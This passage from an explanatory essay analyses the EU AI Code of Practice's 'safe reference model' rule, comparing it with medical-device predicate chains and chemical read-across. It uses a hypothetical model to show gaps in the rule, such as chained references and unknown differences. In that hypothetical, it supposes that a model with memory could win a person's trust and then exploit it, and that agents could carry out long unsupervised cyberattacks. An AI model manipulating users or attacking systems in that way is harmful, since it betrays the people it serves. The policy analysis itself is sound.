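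Muehlematter and colleagues report that only a few recalls so far might have involved the AI components. That is mildly reassuring, although a recall requires someone to notice the fault. The researchers want regulators to pay more attention to what is distinctive about AI when deciding whether two devices are equivalent. Regulators could also compare each new device with both its immediate predicate and the last device in its chain that went through a clinical trial, but chains like those of the surgical meshes might not include such a device.

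### The European Code's safe reference models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a similar rule for AI. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. The Code's safety chapter applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. Signatories must always consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

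A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. The reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. The company has put it through the Code's full risk assessment and found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report. A model already on the market when the Code appeared, on 10 July 2025, is exempt from this condition.
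2. The company knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies, safeguards and the tools it can use. The Code assumes this for a company's own models. It also assumes it for another company's model if the signatory has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's weights.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The exemption for older models resembles the treatment of meshes from before 1976. A model released in early 2025 can be used as evidence that a later one is safe even if the earlier model never passed the assessment, though the earlier model must still meet the other two conditions.

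The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. After looking for ways in which the risk could arise, the company foresees none that differ materially from those for the reference model.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
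3. There are no known differences between the models that the company could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is higher.

The company must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model. If the new model qualifies, some of the company's duties are lighter.

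| Duty | Normal rule | If the model qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Independent evaluators test the model before release | Not required for that risk |
| Access after release | Independent evaluators get free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
| Regular updates | New report every six months for the company's most capable models | Not required if the model qualifies for every risk identified |
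| Publication | Public summary of the report if needed to assess or reduce risks | Not required |

The company still has to run its own tests, maintain safeguards, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a report that explains why both models meet the conditions. ECHA also requires a justification, but it must explain why the effects should match, whereas the Code requires that there be no known dangerous difference. The company doesn't have to publish a summary, so outsiders may be unable to tell that it relied on the rule.

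### A hypothetical model

Suppose a company has fully assessed a model, R, and now wants to release a cheaper one, N. Both models have the same filter against questions about weapons. The invented scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100, with a margin of error of 1 point.

| Risk | R's score | N's score | Other differences | Does N qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 48 | 41 | None known | Yes |
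| Cyberattacks | 62 | 55 | N can run programs for hours without supervision | No |
| Manipulation | 50 | 50.4 | N remembers users between conversations | No |
| Loss of control | 30 | 37 | None known | Probably not |

N's ability to work unsupervised for hours could materially increase the risk of cyberattacks, even though it scores lower than R in that area. In the 2026 break-ins that Irregular investigated, agents usually needed hundreds of steps to get in, so a short benchmark might miss attacks that an agent could carry out in a long session. For manipulation, N's memory lets it win a person's trust over months and then exploit it, which R couldn't do. On loss of control, N scores seven points higher than R, and the company would have to argue that this increase is minor and adds no material risk.

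Outside evaluators therefore have to test N for three of the four risks, and the company can skip outside tests only for weapons. This is roughly how the rule should work, because the evaluators spend their time where N differs from R.

Suppose someone finds a way around R's weapons filter, and R loses its status as a safe reference model. The company then has six months to find another reference model or carry out the tests it skipped. If N's filter has the same weakness, the company can't simply wait, because other parts of the Code require it to act when a model's risks are no longer acceptable, by restricting or withdrawing the model if necessary. The 510(k) studies suggest that this duty to revisit earlier decisions matters, since most of the recalled predicates were recalled only after their successors had been cleared.

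But the Code doesn't clearly prevent chains. A company might argue that it has completed N's assessment, apart from the parts the rule let it skip, and can now use N as the reference model for a third model, P. Nobody outside the company would have tested either N or P for weapons risks. The limit on benchmark scores should stop large increases, but if each model gains one point and the company calls each gain minor, the tenth model after R will score ten points above R. The Code could prevent this by accepting only reference models that independent evaluators have tested for the relevant risk.

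Another weakness is that the Code counts only "known" differences. Models fine-tuned on nearly identical data can behave very differently, as the insecure-code experiments showed, and a quick test of ability might not reveal the difference. The Code includes a model's tendencies among the relevant differences, but a company won't know that two models' tendencies differ if it hasn't checked.

### The case for accepting similarity

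Repeating every test uses many animals and takes up evaluators' time. *Predicting toxicity of chemicals* reports that the six most used toxicity tests take almost 600,000 animals a year in Europe. For AI, the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations of a single risk, and it has provisions for companies that can't find a qualified outside evaluator. Evaluators who spend a month on a slightly smaller copy of a model they have already examined have less time for one with new abilities.

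Millions of people may have used the reference system for years, while a trial of the new product might last a few weeks and involve a few hundred people. If the two products are alike in the ways that matter, the reference system's record is better evidence about rare harms than the trial would be.

The main argument against these rules is that successors can inherit an unnoticed fault from the reference system without undergoing the tests that might have found it. Each successor that appears to work well then seems to confirm that the original was safe. In the surgical mesh chains, a single overlooked fault could have reached more than 100 products. Independent tests of a random sample of successors would give regulators a chance of finding such faults without making every company repeat every test.

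### Why safety needs stronger evidence

The same resemblance can be good enough to justify a test and far too weak to justify skipping one. Suppose a test costs $c$ and would reliably prevent a harm that costs $L$. If $p$ is the probability that the new product has the harmful fault, the test is worth doing when

$$pL > c$$

If the harm would cost 1,000 times as much as the test, the test is worthwhile whenever $p$, the probability that the product has the fault, is above 0.1%. An analyst who wants the test therefore only has to show that $p$ is above this threshold, while a company that wants to skip it has to show that $p$ is below it. If comparison with similar products puts $p$ at about 2%, there is a strong case for testing and the company has no grounds to skip it, even though the product is 98% likely to be free of the fault.

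Similarity rarely gives the company the confidence it needs. Even among the closest pairs in the skin-sensitisation test, about one in twelve had opposite results. The reference system's record can also miss rare harms, as drug trials do. If a harm affects 1 user in 10,000, it may never have appeared among the reference system's few thousand users. A successor with 10 million users would then harm about 1,000 of them, even if it were as safe as the reference system.

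Regulators need better evidence for a ban or a formal warning than for requiring a test, because a mistaken ban or warning does more harm. The Nordic Council of Ministers examined how authorities had used read-across to identify isobutylparaben as a "substance of very high concern". It applied the same elements of ECHA's framework that assessors use when a company argues that a substance is harmless.

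Under the European Code, a company needs to know much more about another model to rely on its safety than to take a warning from it. To use the other model as a safe reference, the company needs detailed knowledge of it and has to show that the new model meets every condition. For warnings, the Code instructs companies to consider incidents and near misses involving any "similar model", defined as one they assume to have materially similar abilities and tendencies, based on whatever public or private information they have. A company that knows a competitor's model only from news reports couldn't use it as a safe reference model, but an accident involving that model could still oblige the company to reassess its own.
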